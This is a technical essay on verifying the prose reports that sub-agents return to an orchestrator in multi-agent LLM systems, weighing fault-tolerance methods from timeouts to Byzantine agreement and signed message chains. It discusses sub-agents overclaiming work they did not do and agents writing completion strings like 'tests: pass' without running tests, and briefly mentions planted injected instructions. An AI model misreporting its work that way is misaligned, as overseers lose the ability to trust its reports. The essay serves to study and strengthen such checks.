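# Checking the Free-Text Results That Sub-Agents Return in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems

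## Delegation, free-text results, and how a semantic error differs from a fault

A hierarchical multi-agent system is software in which one AI agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, reads the output and chooses the next call. Sub-agents usually report back in ordinary prose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this pattern in both its research feature and its coding tool, Claude Code.

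A model can easily produce prose that is hard for a program to check. If a sub-agent crashes, ordinary software can detect it. If it returns a fluent but wrong paragraph on time, the orchestrator has little except the paragraph itself from which to detect the error. Engineers have worked on unreliable components for decades, under the names of dependability and fault tolerance, but it is not obvious how much of their work applies to a component whose output is an English sentence.

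Suppose a function, `parse_date`, is deprecated, meaning that it still works but its maintainers plan to remove it. Someone has to find every place that calls it, so an orchestrator gives a sub-agent 40 source files and asks for every use. The sub-agent replies, "I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses." The orchestrator must now decide whether to change those three places and delete the function.

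### What passes between the two agents

The orchestrator begins by writing an instruction. In Claude Code this is a single string, and according to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, it is the only content the orchestrator passes to the sub-agent. The sub-agent also starts with its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and usually a file of project notes, but it does not see the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. In recent versions of Claude Code, the orchestrator can start a fork on its own unless the developer adds a rule against it. If the orchestrator has found that some files import `parse_date` under a second name but leaves that out of the string, an ordinary sub-agent starts without that information.

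The sub-agent then works in its own context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at one time. It might search for the function's name, open some files, try a second search pattern, run into a directory it has no permission to read and move on. The orchestrator receives only the final message. In a simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files (a token is a word or a piece of one) and returns a 420-token summary, plus a short trailer with token counts and the running time. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but this reduction in text is the reason for delegating.

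The trace, meaning the recorded sequence of tool calls and outputs, remains available for a while after a sub-agent finishes. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that Claude Code keeps each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, by default for 30 days, and that the orchestrator can usually resume a finished sub-agent with its history intact. This file is outside the context in which the orchestrator makes its decision. A developer could write a program that compares the transcript with the reply, but ordinary delegation includes no such step. If the orchestrator resumes the sub-agent to ask whether it really read everything, it gets more free text from the same sub-agent.

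### Why developers accept prose

Sub-agents return free text mainly because nobody knows beforehand what they will find. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argues that the steps of a research task can't be fixed in advance, because each discovery changes what is worth looking at next. The shape of the result can't be fixed in advance either. Even in the 40-file job, the sub-agent may discover that two of the files are machine-generated, or that a test calls the old function on purpose. A form with fields for "file" and "line" has no place for such findings, but a paragraph can include them.

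Limited context is the other reason. The engineers describe search as compression: several sub-agents read a great deal in parallel, and each condenses its reading for the lead agent. Sending every trace back to the orchestrator would fill the context that delegation was meant to keep free. On an internal evaluation, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. However, the company was testing its own product on an evaluation it has not published, and the same post attributes much of the advantage of such systems to their using more tokens, about 15 times as many as a chat.

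Information can be lost each time an agent summarizes a result. According to lecture slides from UT Austin on passing work between agents, source links, qualifiers and open questions are among the first things to disappear from a summary, and a summary of that summary keeps only the conclusion. The slides offer this as practical advice and report no experiment, but the risk is real in a system with several layers. Sub-agents in Claude Code can start sub-agents of their own, three layers deep by default, and the top agent may paraphrase the result once more for the user. In the 40-file job, "Three that I could find, but I couldn't open `legacy/`" would become "three", and the summary would also omit the failed search and any doubt about whether a call inside commented-out code counts as a use.

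### A typed value and a paragraph

Conventional programs pass typed values. A function that counts uses returns an integer, and the calling program can reject anything that is not a whole number of zero or more. A schema check does the same for whole records, testing mechanically that a result has the required fields, with the right types and within the permitted ranges. A typed value can still be wrong, as when the function returns 3 and the answer is 7. But its intended meaning is clear, and another program can compare it directly with other values. Free text must be interpreted first. Given "I found three uses, though one looks like dead code", a program has to work out whether the count is three or two before it can test anything.

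A common compromise is to put the prose inside a structure:

`{"status": "complete", "summary": "I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses."}`

A schema check on this object can confirm that `status` holds one of the allowed words and that `summary` holds some text. The object would still pass if "three" were changed to "nine", or if the whole sentence were replaced with unrelated text. A stricter schema would not fix this. Suppose a sub-agent returns exactly the same object for two code repositories, one with three uses of `parse_date` and one with seven. The check has only the object as its input, so it must give the same result both times, even though the summary is true of only one repository. The check can't verify the word "complete" either, because the sub-agent wrote that too.

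A more detailed schema can help a second program check the result. If the schema requires a file name and line number for every use, the program can open those lines and look for the function. This would catch invented uses but miss the ones the sub-agent left out, which are the ones that break the software once the function is removed.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the same gap as one between a coordination contract and a verification contract. In its sketch of a typical orchestrator, a session counts as finished when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and the declaration has held for at least two confirmations. None of these conditions involves running or reading the work. A later component in the sketch accepts any message that contains "tests: pass", whether the string summarises a real test run or the agent simply wrote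 it. The paper is conceptual and its code is schematic, so it doesn't show how often production systems are built this carelessly.

Anthropic documents that before version 2.1.199 of Claude Code, when a service error ended a sub-agent's run, the orchestrator could receive the error message as the sub-agent's findings, since an error message is also a valid string. The program now reports a failure, or marks the output as partial if the sub-agent had already written something. It can do this because it knows how the run ended, which is information from outside the text. Claude Code also scans each final report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, in case a web page or file has planted instructions there. Neither check detects a false count of function calls.

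### Two kinds of claim

"I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses" contains two claims that need different evidence. "Three uses" is a claim about the world, in this case the contents of the files, and testing it requires reading them. "I reviewed all 40 files" is a claim about the agent's own work, and testing it requires checking the trace. When the trace shows that the agent did not do what it says, the statement is an overclaim.

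Either claim can be true without the other. A sub-agent that opened only 12 files may still give the right number if all three uses were in those 12. One that read every file may overlook a call and report too few. A developer who has only confirmed that the count was right on a few test cases has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the sub-agent reads the files it says it reads.

A sub-agent's claim about the work it did matters most when it reports that something is absent. Pointing to three lines can show that three uses exist, but the claim that there are *only* three depends entirely on how thorough the search was, and the reply contains only the sub-agent's own word on that. Much delegated work produces findings of this kind, such as that a module has no security holes or that no earlier paper addresses a question. The trace can show that the agent opened a file, and perhaps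 how much of it the tool returned, but it cannot show that the model took line 212 into account.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the usual vocabulary for unreliable systems. It distinguishes three terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. The failure of one component is in turn a fault for whatever depends on it.

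Suppose that the 40 files really contain seven uses, and that four of them are in files which import `parse_date` under a shorter name. The chain might run like this:

1. The sub-agent searches for `parse_date(`, with the opening bracket, and so cannot match the four renamed calls. The inadequate search is the fault.
2. The sub-agent's context now holds a list of three uses where there should be seven. This is an error, and at this stage a second search could still put it right.
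3. The sub-agent writes "found three uses". The wrong state has reached its output, so the sub-agent has failed.
4. The orchestrator reads the sentence. For the orchestrator this is an external fault, and it produces a new error, a plan that lists three places to change.
5. The orchestrator edits the three places, deletes the function and tells the user that the job is done. The program crashes at the four remaining calls, and now the whole system has failed.

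Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never cause a failure, either because some redundancy in the system stops them or because nothing ever uses the incorrect part of the state. If the orchestrator runs a good test suite before deleting anything, or decides to keep the function for another year, the wrong count does no damage.

They also sort failures from four viewpoints. The first is whether the failure affects the content of the service, its timing, or both, as when a system halts or babbles. The second is whether a detecting mechanism signals the failure to the user. These mechanisms can also fail, either by raising false alarms or by failing to signal a real failure. The third applies when a system has two or more users, who may all see the same wrong service or may see different things, which is called a Byzantine failure. The fourth is the severity of the consequences, from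 minor to catastrophic.

A *semantic error* is a result that arrives on time and well formed but is false, unsupported, or an answer to a different question. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, it is a content failure of the sub-agent that no mechanism signals. The name doesn't quite fit that taxonomy, which reserves "error" for the wrong state inside an agent and treats the false message as a failure of its sender and a fault for its recipient. The taxonomy also uses "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing, which is among the easier failures to notice. But people who say an agent failed silently generally mean that it delivered something wrong and nobody raised an alarm, which the taxonomy calls an *unsignaled* failure.

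Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that teams of language models resemble networks of computers in four respects: each member works from local information, members exchange messages, they run at the same time, and any of them can fail. They also note two differences. The messages are in ambiguous natural language, and a language model's failures can be "semantic and probabilistic", whereas models of distributed systems often assume well-defined failure modes. The second difference is smaller than it looks, because wrong content, which includes a false report, is one of the oldest categories in the dependability literature. Avižienis and colleagues also describe a class of "elusive" faults, which engineers cannot reliably reproduce.

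The ambiguity is the more serious problem, because it affects the specification. Detecting a content failure requires comparing the result with some statement of what would have been correct. For a sorting routine, that statement fits on one line. For delegated research there may be none, and Anthropic observes that research outputs are hard to evaluate by program because they are free text and rarely have a single right answer. In an early version of its system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the automotive chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The first sub-agent complied with its instructions as worded, so it is unclear whether it failed. Avižienis and colleagues anticipated such cases. They judge failure against what the system is meant to do, even when the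 written specification says otherwise, and they call a divergence between the two a specification fault. They concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only from the consequences.

Anthropic's remedy was to have the orchestrator write instructions that each include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This reduces misunderstanding and gives a checker something to compare the result with, but some ambiguity usually remains. Even "every use of `parse_date`" leaves unclear whether to count mentions in comments, calls through a wrapper function, or names that the program assembles at runtime.

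### Five ways the 40-file reply can go wrong

The table assumes that the orchestrator expects an object with a `status` and a `summary`. It shows what a program could detect from the reply alone, without understanding the English in it.

| What went wrong | What the orchestrator receives | Kind of failure | Can a program notice from the reply alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Nothing | Halt | Yes, with a time limit |
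| Malformed reply | Half an object, or one with no `summary` | Content, signalled by the parser | Yes, with a schema check |
| Wrong count: seven uses exist | "I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses." | Content, unsignalled | No |
| Unread files: the sub-agent opened 12 | The same sentence | Content, unsignalled | No |
| Different function: the sub-agent searched for `parse_datetime` | The same sentence | Content, unsignalled | No |

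The second row applies only if the orchestrator requires a format. If it accepts any text, hardly any reply is malformed, and a truncated sentence or a stray error message counts as a result. Developers who loosen the format to allow unexpected findings also lose one of the two easy ways to detect a failure.

In the last three rows, the orchestrator receives exactly the same text it would have received if everything had gone well. A digital signature on the message would still verify, and even a person or model that understood the text perfectly could not tell these failures from a success from the reply alone. Detecting each failure requires a different piece of evidence from outside the reply.

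A program can check the wrong count by searching the files, provided that someone has defined precisely what a use is. If the search repeats the sub-agent's mistake with the opening bracket, it will also return three.

A program can detect unread files by comparing the trace with the list of 40 names, without interpreting the reply. However, one search command can scan all 40 files without opening any of them individually, so a count of opened files would wrongly flag a sub-agent that had covered everything. Here too, the instruction should have specified whether scanning a file for one string counts as having "reviewed" it.

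Searching for a different function is the oddest of the five, because the reply may contain no false statement. The sub-agent did review 40 files and find three uses, but they were uses of `parse_datetime`, and the reply never names the function. Both claims could pass a check against the trace and the files, so the mistake comes to light only when someone compares the work with the original request. That comparison is easy here because the request contains an exact name and the trace contains the search string. If the request were to research the semiconductor shortage, there would be no string to compare.

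## Theory: what each fault-tolerance method detects and what it assumes

Most fault-tolerance methods compare a component's behaviour with something outside it, such as a clock, a checksum, a test or a second copy of the answer. A method can only detect faults that show up in its comparison. The false reply "I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses" is a good test case for each method. As before, the files contain seven uses, four of them under a shorter name that the sub-agent's search missed.

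### Timeouts and heartbeats

With a timeout, the orchestrator treats a sub-agent as dead if it hasn't replied within a set time after being given the job, such as ten minutes. A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals while it works, so the orchestrator can notice a crash sooner. Both methods assume an upper limit on how long a healthy component stays quiet, because without one the orchestrator can't tell a slow component from a dead one. That limit is hard to set for a language model agent, which might need one minute or fifteen for the same 40 files, depending on what it finds.

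A timeout doesn't catch a false reply that arrives on time. Heartbeats don't help either, since the program that runs the agent can keep sending them while the agent repeats a useless search. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, suggests more informative signals. The orchestrator could poll a status address, or the sub-agent could publish events such as `CHECKPOINT_REACHED` and `TASK_COMPLETED`. But the sub-agent issues these events itself, so somebody still has to check whether `TASK_COMPLETED` is true. The paper also describes indirect monitoring, in which the orchestrator infers progress from changes in a shared file system or code repository. This evidence doesn't depend on what the sub-agent reports, but a job that only reads files produces no such changes.

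### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a number computed from the contents of a message. The recipient computes it again, and a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way. A plain checksum reliably detects only accidental changes, because anyone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new one. A sender creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed the message and that it hasn't changed since.

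A checksum would catch a change from "three" to "nine" in transit, but if the sub-agent wrote the wrong number, the checksum still matches and the signature still verifies. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that signing stops one agent from impersonating another but doesn't protect against a plausible message from an agent that an attacker controls. The same problem arises without an attacker when a sub-agent searches badly. Signatures also add little protection in many systems, because the orchestrator and its sub-agents run inside one program on one machine.

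### Retries, checkpoints and sagas

A retry repeats a failed step in case the cause has gone away. It suits brief faults, such as a dropped connection, if repeating the step is harmless. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state, from which the job can resume after a crash. Both methods need something else to signal the failure, and nothing does when a sub-agent returns a wrong result as free text.

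Suppose the orchestrator retries anyway. Language model output is usually partly random, so the second attempt may use a better search pattern and find seven uses. The orchestrator then has two answers, three and seven, and the retry provides no basis for choosing between them. If the orchestrator had information about the renamed imports but left it out of its instruction, every new attempt will lack that information too. Checkpoints can make matters worse, because a checkpoint saved after the bad search contains the list of three uses, and restarting from it restores the mistake.

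Tomašev and colleagues base the response to a failure on whether the work is reversible. An orchestrator could automatically hand a reversible sub-task to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible, critical one should stop the work or bring in a human. They also warn that a task may bounce between barely qualified agents, and propose cooldown periods to prevent this.

Database engineers use sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987, to undo work that has already taken effect. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step that may need undoing with a compensating step. Either all the steps run, or the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. For the deprecated function, the steps might be to edit the three known uses, delete the function and publish a new release. If the release crashes, the compensations withdraw it, restore the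 function and undo the edits.

This could save the developers some trouble, but it was the crash that revealed the mistake, not the saga. Some actions, such as sending an email, also have no real compensation. Although the saga restores the files, the orchestrator's context still contains the sentence about three uses. Unless someone removes or corrects that sentence, the next plan will start from the same count.

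### Recovery blocks

Randell (1975), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, put a test of the result inside the recovery method. His recovery block works like this:

1. The system saves its current state.
2. It runs the primary version of a piece of work.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, the system discards the saved state and moves on.
5. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state, runs an alternate version and applies the test again.
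6. If no version passes, the block signals a failure to whatever larger block contains it.

Randell's best-known example sorts a list of numbers. Its acceptance test requires the output to be in order and to have the same sum as the input. A program that turned 2 and 4 into 3 and 3 would pass, so the test is incomplete. Randell required an acceptance test only to be a good enough check to justify continuing, not to prove correctness.

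The same applies to tests of the 40-file reply. A test that only opens the three reported lines would accept it. A better test would search all 40 files for the name `parse_date`, without the bracket, and require the report to account for every file that contains it. This would catch the mistake because a line such as `from dates import parse_date as pd` contains the full name, even though later calls to `pd` do not. It would also raise false alarms over comments that contain the name, which a person or program would then have to sort out.

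A recovery block can catch this semantic error, but only if the acceptance test doesn't repeat the sub-agent's mistake with the bracket. If the alternate is the same model with the same instruction, it may well fail in the same way. An ordinary text search or a different model has a better chance of succeeding. In some systems a planning model writes the acceptance tests, and those tests may themselves need checking.

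### Replication

Replication means having several components do the same job and comparing their answers. Two copies can reveal a disagreement, and three can outvote a single wrong answer. Mieczkowski and colleagues list redundancy, replication and consensus among the ways both computer networks and teams of language models can tolerate faults. Replication works to the extent that the copies fail independently. If three sub-agents all make the mistake of searching only for `parse_date(`, each reports the same three uses, and this common-cause error looks to the orchestrator like strong confirmation.

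Voting can discard the right answer. If one of three sub-agents notices renamed imports and correctly reports seven uses, while the other two miss them and report three, the majority vote returns three. For a search, it makes more sense to pool every location that any sub-agent found and then open each one, because confirming a reported use is easier than finding a missing one. This works only if the replies list locations, since counts alone can't be pooled.

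| Method | Detects | Assumes | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, heartbeat | A crash, a halt or a very late reply | A known limit on healthy silence | Any reply that arrives on time |
| Checksum | Accidental changes in transit | The sender computed it from the intended message | Anything false that the sender wrote |
| Signature | Forgery and changes after signing | The private key is secret and belongs to the named sender | False statements by the real sender |
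| Retry, checkpoint | Nothing by itself | Another method signals the failure, and the cause is temporary | Every failure that nobody signals |
| Saga | Nothing by itself | Another method signals the failure, and the steps can be compensated | Every failure that nobody signals |
| Recovery block | Whatever its acceptance test covers | The test's author did not share the worker's mistake | Wrong results that satisfy the test |
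| Replication | Disagreement between copies | Copies rarely make the same mistake | Mistakes that most of the copies share |

### Byzantine agreement

In replication with a single recipient, a faulty component gives one wrong answer. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily, and can give different answers to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described the resulting problem as one of generals camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must guarantee two conditions:

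- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

The difficulty depends on whether the generals can sign their messages. With unsigned messages, a lieutenant knows who is speaking to him but can't prove to anyone else what he heard, and three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Lecture notes from Imperial College London give an example in which the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey his loyal commander and attack. But the commander might instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1 must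 retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things, which breaks the rule that they obey the same order.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each then follows the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still gets the true order from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay honestly, so they have the same three values and reach the same decision, provided they agreed beforehand what to do when there is no majority.

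Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If a method worked for 3f generals, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f of them. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would solve the three-general case with one traitor, which is impossible. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can show the others the order he received, and a commander who signs two different orders gives himself away. Lamport and colleagues show that with signed messages the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are.

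This procedure does not detect the false count. Suppose the sub-agent is the commander, its "order" is "three uses", and three other agents are the lieutenants. The sub-agent sends the same sentence to all of them, they relay it faithfully, and everyone adopts "three", so both conditions hold. The second condition requires the others to adopt the false count because the sub-agent followed the protocol, which is all that "loyal" means. Dolev et al. (1982) describe Byzantine agreement as "a kind of guaranteed multicast of a value". Multicast means delivery to several recipients, and the guarantee is that they all end up with the same value, whether or not it is true.

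### When one orchestrator counts the votes

A hierarchical system usually doesn't need Byzantine agreement between its sub-agents. If every result goes to one orchestrator, a sub-agent can't send conflicting versions of a result to different recipients. This becomes possible when sub-agents pass results directly to each other, or when several orchestrators have to act on the same report.

If the developers also trust the orchestrator to count correctly, 2f + 1 answers are enough to outvote up to f wrong ones, because at least f + 1 answers, a majority, will be right. Three answers can outvote one wrong answer, and five can outvote two. With only 2f answers, f right ones could tie with f wrong ones. This assumes that all the right answers match and that no more than f answers are wrong, a limit the developers have to estimate.

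With numbers, matching is simple. But consider these three replies:

- "I found three uses."
- "There are three uses, one of which looks like dead code."
- "I found two live uses."

The replies are all different strings, so a program that compares them exactly finds no majority. A looser comparison might treat the first two as equivalent because both say three, and the last two as equivalent because both imply two live uses, yet the first and last seem to disagree. Similarity in meaning doesn't sort texts into neat groups, so the result of the vote may depend on which pair the program compares first.

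The orchestrator can ask a language model whether two replies mean the same thing, but that model can also be wrong, and the 2f + 1 count doesn't allow for its errors. It is safer to have each sub-agent return a list of file names and line numbers and to vote on each location separately. Open-ended research may not produce such a list, and then somebody has to decide which differences matter.

### Does Byzantine fault tolerance assume deterministic agents?

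Chu's survey claims that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes agents whose behaviour is "deterministic" and "verifiable", and argues that its guarantees therefore do not apply to language model agents, which are neither. This argument is right about one part of the theory but wrong about another. If it were right about both, most of the theory above would be irrelevant to sub-agents.

Byzantine agreement makes no assumption about how a general chooses his order, so he may even choose it at random. The loyal generals must follow the rules for sending, relaying and counting messages, and ordinary software can do this for an agent. The protocol will therefore get the same text to every recipient, however much randomness goes into a sub-agent's report. The theory also doesn't require anyone to verify that a general is loyal, because the protocols are designed for loyal generals who don't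 know who the traitors are.

State machine replication, by contrast, runs several copies of a program that start in the same state and carry out the same commands in the same order, so that the service survives if some copies fail. The correct copies must be deterministic, or their states will diverge and their answers will stop matching. Castro and Liskov state this requirement in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), one of the two works that Chu cites for the claim. Their client accepts a result once f + 1 copies have returned it, because at most f copies are assumed to be faulty and so at least one of those must be correct. This rule fails when the copies are language models and the client compares raw text, because two healthy sub-agents given the same instruction will usually write different paragraphs.

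Castro and Liskov also had to handle values that might differ slightly between copies, such as the time at which a file changed. They had one copy propose a value and the others agree on it before they all used it. The same approach works for language models: one sub-agent writes the report, and the copies agree on that text instead of each generating their own. This keeps the copies consistent with each other, but the report may still be false.

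To support the stronger claim, Chu says that Jo and Park (2025) "prove" that Byzantine robustness for such agents requires new ways of verifying behaviour, which no classical protocol provides. Their paper, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, contains no such proof. It presents a working design, DecentLLMs, in which some agents write answers and others score them. The design uses Byzantine reliable broadcast, an existing method for distributing a message when some participants may be faulty, to make sure that every evaluator receives the same answers and scores. So Jo and Park rely on the kind of protocol that Chu calls inapplicable. They mention the randomness of language models only briefly, as a challenge for a future use of the system with blockchain contracts.

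In Jo and Park's design, each evaluator scores every answer on five criteria, such as factual contradiction and failure to follow the instruction. The system combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of extreme scores can't move this point far. The method assumes that most evaluators are honest and that network delays have a known limit. Jo and Park also assume that honest agents sometimes hallucinate, so an honest majority can still be wrong.

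In the paper's worked example, eight honest evaluators and one malicious one scored ten answers. The winning answer was correct, with a combined score of 88.2. However, a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0, ahead of two correct answers with 80.4 and 55.6. One honest evaluator gave that wrong answer full marks, one point more than it gave the winner. The paper says that the evaluators' scoring needs to become more reliable. Robust averaging protected the result from the malicious evaluator, but it can't correct a misjudgement that most of the honest evaluators share.

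Chu's better objection concerns f, the fixed maximum number of faulty participants that a classical protocol can tolerate. An attack that spreads from agent to agent could push the number of faulty agents above f. Ordinary mistakes could do the same if all the agents run the same model and misread the same instruction.

### Where the final check belongs

If agreement and delivery can't establish that a report is true, some other check has to. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) gives a principle for where to put it. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argue that some functions can be complete and correct only if the applications at the two ends of a communication system help perform them. Checks in between may be useful, usually because they save time, but they can't replace the check at the ends.

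The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, the software may garble it in memory, the network may lose a packet, or either machine may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. The receiving computer should write the file to disk, read it back, compute a checksum and compare it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again.

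The paper also describes a case at MIT where programmers relied on the checksum that each link in a network had. One of the computers joining the links had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The checksums did not detect the swap because it happened inside that computer, after one link's check and before the next. Over time, the fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printed listings.

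In the `parse_date` job, the message from sub-agent to orchestrator corresponds to one link. A signature on the message, a schema check, and even a careful reading by the orchestrator are intermediate checks. The user wanted the function gone and the program still working, so the final check should delete the function in a separate copy of the code, then build the program and run its tests. This end-state check needs neither the sub-agent's sentence nor its trace, and it can catch the four missed calls regardless of why the sub-agent missed them.

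The earlier checks still save money because they can catch a bad search before the orchestrator edits the code. They also help identify which sub-agent was at fault, which an error message from the final check may not show. If an action can't be reversed, the final check has to come before it, which is why the test above uses a copy.

The file-transfer example is easier to check than most delegated work because the sender has the original file. A sub-agent's report on the causes of a chip shortage has no original to compare it with. The end-to-end argument still implies that whoever knows what the report is for should check it, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

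### Coordination contracts, verification contracts and chains of delegation

Romanchuk and Bondar's distinction between coordination and verification contracts fits most of the methods above. Timeouts, checksums, retries and agreement protocols help establish that the agents followed the procedure and that the message arrived. Acceptance tests and end-state checks assess whether the work is correct. Romanchuk and Bondar don't consider an orchestrator defective if it only coordinates, but problems arise when people treat completing the procedure as proof that the work is correct.

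Romanchuk and Bondar apply the same reasoning to automated software tests, which bears on the check proposed above. A passing test run doesn't show that there were enough tests. If no test runs the four renamed calls, and the language looks up names only when the code runs, the program builds and passes every test, but the calls fail later for a user. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding more automated tests can make things worse, because busy reviewers start relying on the test result instead of reading the code. That is plausible, but they derive it from assumptions about limited human attention and don't measure any reviewers. The effect also depends on what the new test does, since one that catches the failing calls is useful even if nobody reads the code.

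Checking is more complicated in longer chains of delegation, such as when agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C. Tomašev and colleagues propose recursive verification, in which B checks C's work, and A then checks both B's own work and whether B checked C properly. B passes its result up the chain with signed attestations, such as "Sub-task_2 completed, quality score: 0.87". A never has to inspect C, which may be impossible if C belongs to another company, but A has to trust B's ability to check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having an independent body certify B's checking process.

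The example of the 40 files shows the weakness. C reports three uses, B reads the reply, finds it convincing and signs a statement that the sub-task is complete. A verifies B's signature, which is valid. Suppose B's checks miss one wrong count in five (an invented figure). If every agent above B only verifies signatures, one wrong count in five reaches the top, however many layers there are. Extra layers help only if they look at new evidence, for instance if B has to attach the list of files and the search commands, and A repeats a few of the searches.

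The framework tries to address this at the planning stage by having the orchestrator keep splitting a task until it can verify each part. That suits the function search, which divides naturally into listing every file that contains the name and deciding what each mention is. It is much less clear how to split a literature review that way, and the paper acknowledges that people can disagree about subjective work even with precise criteria.

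They also list cryptographic proofs among the possible checks. Such a proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input, without revealing the input. It could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a search for `parse_date(` ran over all 40 files and matched three lines, but the orchestrator would still break the program by acting on that result.

### What a signed chain of messages proves

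*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail what signatures can establish along a chain of agents. Without an orchestrator, each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to the next agent. An extension of the protocol covers tasks that split into branches whose results are later combined.

Every message contains the task's identifier, a timestamp, the step number, the deadline, the sender and recipient, the result of that step, the remaining work, the list of permitted agents and a hash of the previous message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, so an auditor can detect whether anyone has altered, removed or reordered earlier messages. The sender signs the whole message. Agents also record the steps they have accepted, so an attacker can't make them repeat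 old work by resending a valid message.

The paper derives several guarantees from this. An attacker has only a negligible probability of producing a chain that the auditor accepts but that attributes to an honest agent a message it never signed, or gives an honest agent's message a false predecessor. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step and the auditor obtains both, they prove that the agent misbehaved. If a task misses its deadline, the auditor can narrow the blame to the two agents on either side of the last recorded handover, but can't always tell which of them is at fault.

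These results assume that the signatures and hashes are secure, that each key belongs to the agent it names, and that malicious agents do not collude. They also assume that the user and the auditor are honest and that messages between honest agents arrive. The deadline result further assumes that honest agents always respond in time, so an honest agent that is slow would come under suspicion.

The record, which the paper calls a "verified execution trace", contains the messages that agents sent each other, including whatever each agent claimed to have done. It is not a list of tool calls and their outputs. Suppose the sub-agent opened 12 files and signed "I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses." The chain proves that this sub-agent made that statement, at that step, in reply to that request, but it is no evidence that the sub-agent opened the other 28 files. Proof of who said what is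 useful when several companies' agents work together and one of them later denies having made a statement.

Laws and colleagues recognise that an agent can follow the protocol perfectly and still return a wrong answer, so they add a second audit in which a language model reads the contents of the chain. But in the prompt, they tell the model that an attack has taken place and ask it to name the agent responsible. This is a reasonable way to investigate a known failure, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether an ordinary reply is true, because someone must already suspect that something went wrong.

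Signatures from the program that serves the files would give stronger evidence about the work. If that program signed a record of each file it returned, the orchestrator would have proof of what the sub-agent received, and could tell if it claimed to have opened 40 files but had opened only 12. The orchestrator would still need a separate check on whether the sub-agent counted correctly.

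## Experiments in which several agents answer the same question

An orchestrator that doubts a sub-agent's answer can put the same question to several others and take the majority answer. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently. Researchers have tested whether mistakes are independent since the 1980s, first with programs written by people and later with language models.

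### What a majority vote gains

Suppose each sub-agent miscounts the uses of `parse_date` 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the orchestrator takes the majority answer of three. Exactly two agents err with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, because any of the three could be the correct one. All three err with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single agent. With five agents the error rate is 5.8%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more agents are added.

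Suppose that half of the 20% error rate comes from a common cause. In 10% of cases, something misleads every agent, such as an instruction that doesn't mention the renamed imports. In the other 90%, each agent errs independently with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall error rate at 20%. A majority of three is then wrong 10% + 0.9 × 3.4% = 13.1% of the time. Using five agents lowers this to 11.0%, and adding more cannot bring it below 10%.

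Voting can even increase the error rate when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose that a quarter of the questions are hard, and that each agent gets those wrong 80% of the time and the rest always right. Each agent's average error rate is 20%, but a majority vote of three agents is wrong on 89.6% of the hard questions, or 22.4% of all questions.

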